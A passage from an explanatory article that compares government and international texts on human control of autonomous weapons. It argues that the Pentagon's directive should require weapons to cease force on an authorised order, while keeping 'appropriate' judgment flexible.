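| Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill (June 2026) | Only if it becomes law | Judgment in planning attacks | None reported |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | Its "must" rules bind ministry staff | Supervision, or judgment in setting limits | Its central phrase doesn't mention one |
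| NATO principles (2021) | No | Appropriate interaction with the machine | Yes, as one possible response to unintended behaviour |
| Chinese papers (2018 and 2022) | No | Human control, in no set form | Yes, at any time |
| Russian papers (early 2020s) | No | Human control, in a form each country chooses | Yes, by an operator or a higher-level control system |
| Political declaration (2023) | No | Judgment | Yes, as an example of a safeguard |
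| Red Cross proposal (2021) | No, but it asks for a treaty | Supervision | Yes, in time to make a difference |
| UN instrument due by 2028 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Governments differ far more over approval and binding rules than over deactivation. None of these texts claims a right to build weapons that resist shutdown by their own commanders, and most mention some way of switching a weapon off. But the most explicit wording on deactivation is in non-binding texts. The American directive, which is binding, does not specify how fast or from where an operator must be able to stop a weapon.

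### The dispute over "appropriate"

Critics say that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too loose to restrain anyone. The Pentagon, which wants the weapons, also decides what is appropriate. It could require an officer to approve every shot from one drone, let another find and attack targets on its own for hours, and call both appropriate. If the second drone killed a family, it would be hard to show that anyone had broken the rule. Campaigners want the phrase "meaningful human control" because it suggests that some levels of human involvement are too low to count.

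The US government says the looseness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. Requiring approval of each shot would make a ship's automatic gun useless, but supervision alone would be too weak a requirement for a drone that searches a town, where the operator might have plenty of time to look at each target.

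That reply is convincing about approval. The campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", also has no agreed definition. Just Security calls the two standards equally ambiguous, and Britain's policy adopts the phrase but still leaves the amount of control to circumstances.

Rules about stopping weapons can be strict even though rules about approving their use need to be flexible. A rule could require any weapon with a working communications link to cease using force when an authorised person orders it to. It would suit both the ship's gun and the drone over the town, because being able to halt a weapon causes almost no delay unless someone gives the order. Weapons without a link would need a different rule, such as a maximum time before they deactivate themselves. Governments have already agreed such rules for scattered mines.

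Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be out of date within six months. That is a fair reason not to write today's sensors or software into law. A requirement to stop on an authorised order should stay relevant longer than most rules, because it doesn't depend on how a weapon finds its targets. The Pentagon could add this requirement to the revised directive in one sentence and leave "appropriate" to cover the decisions that vary from one weapon to another.
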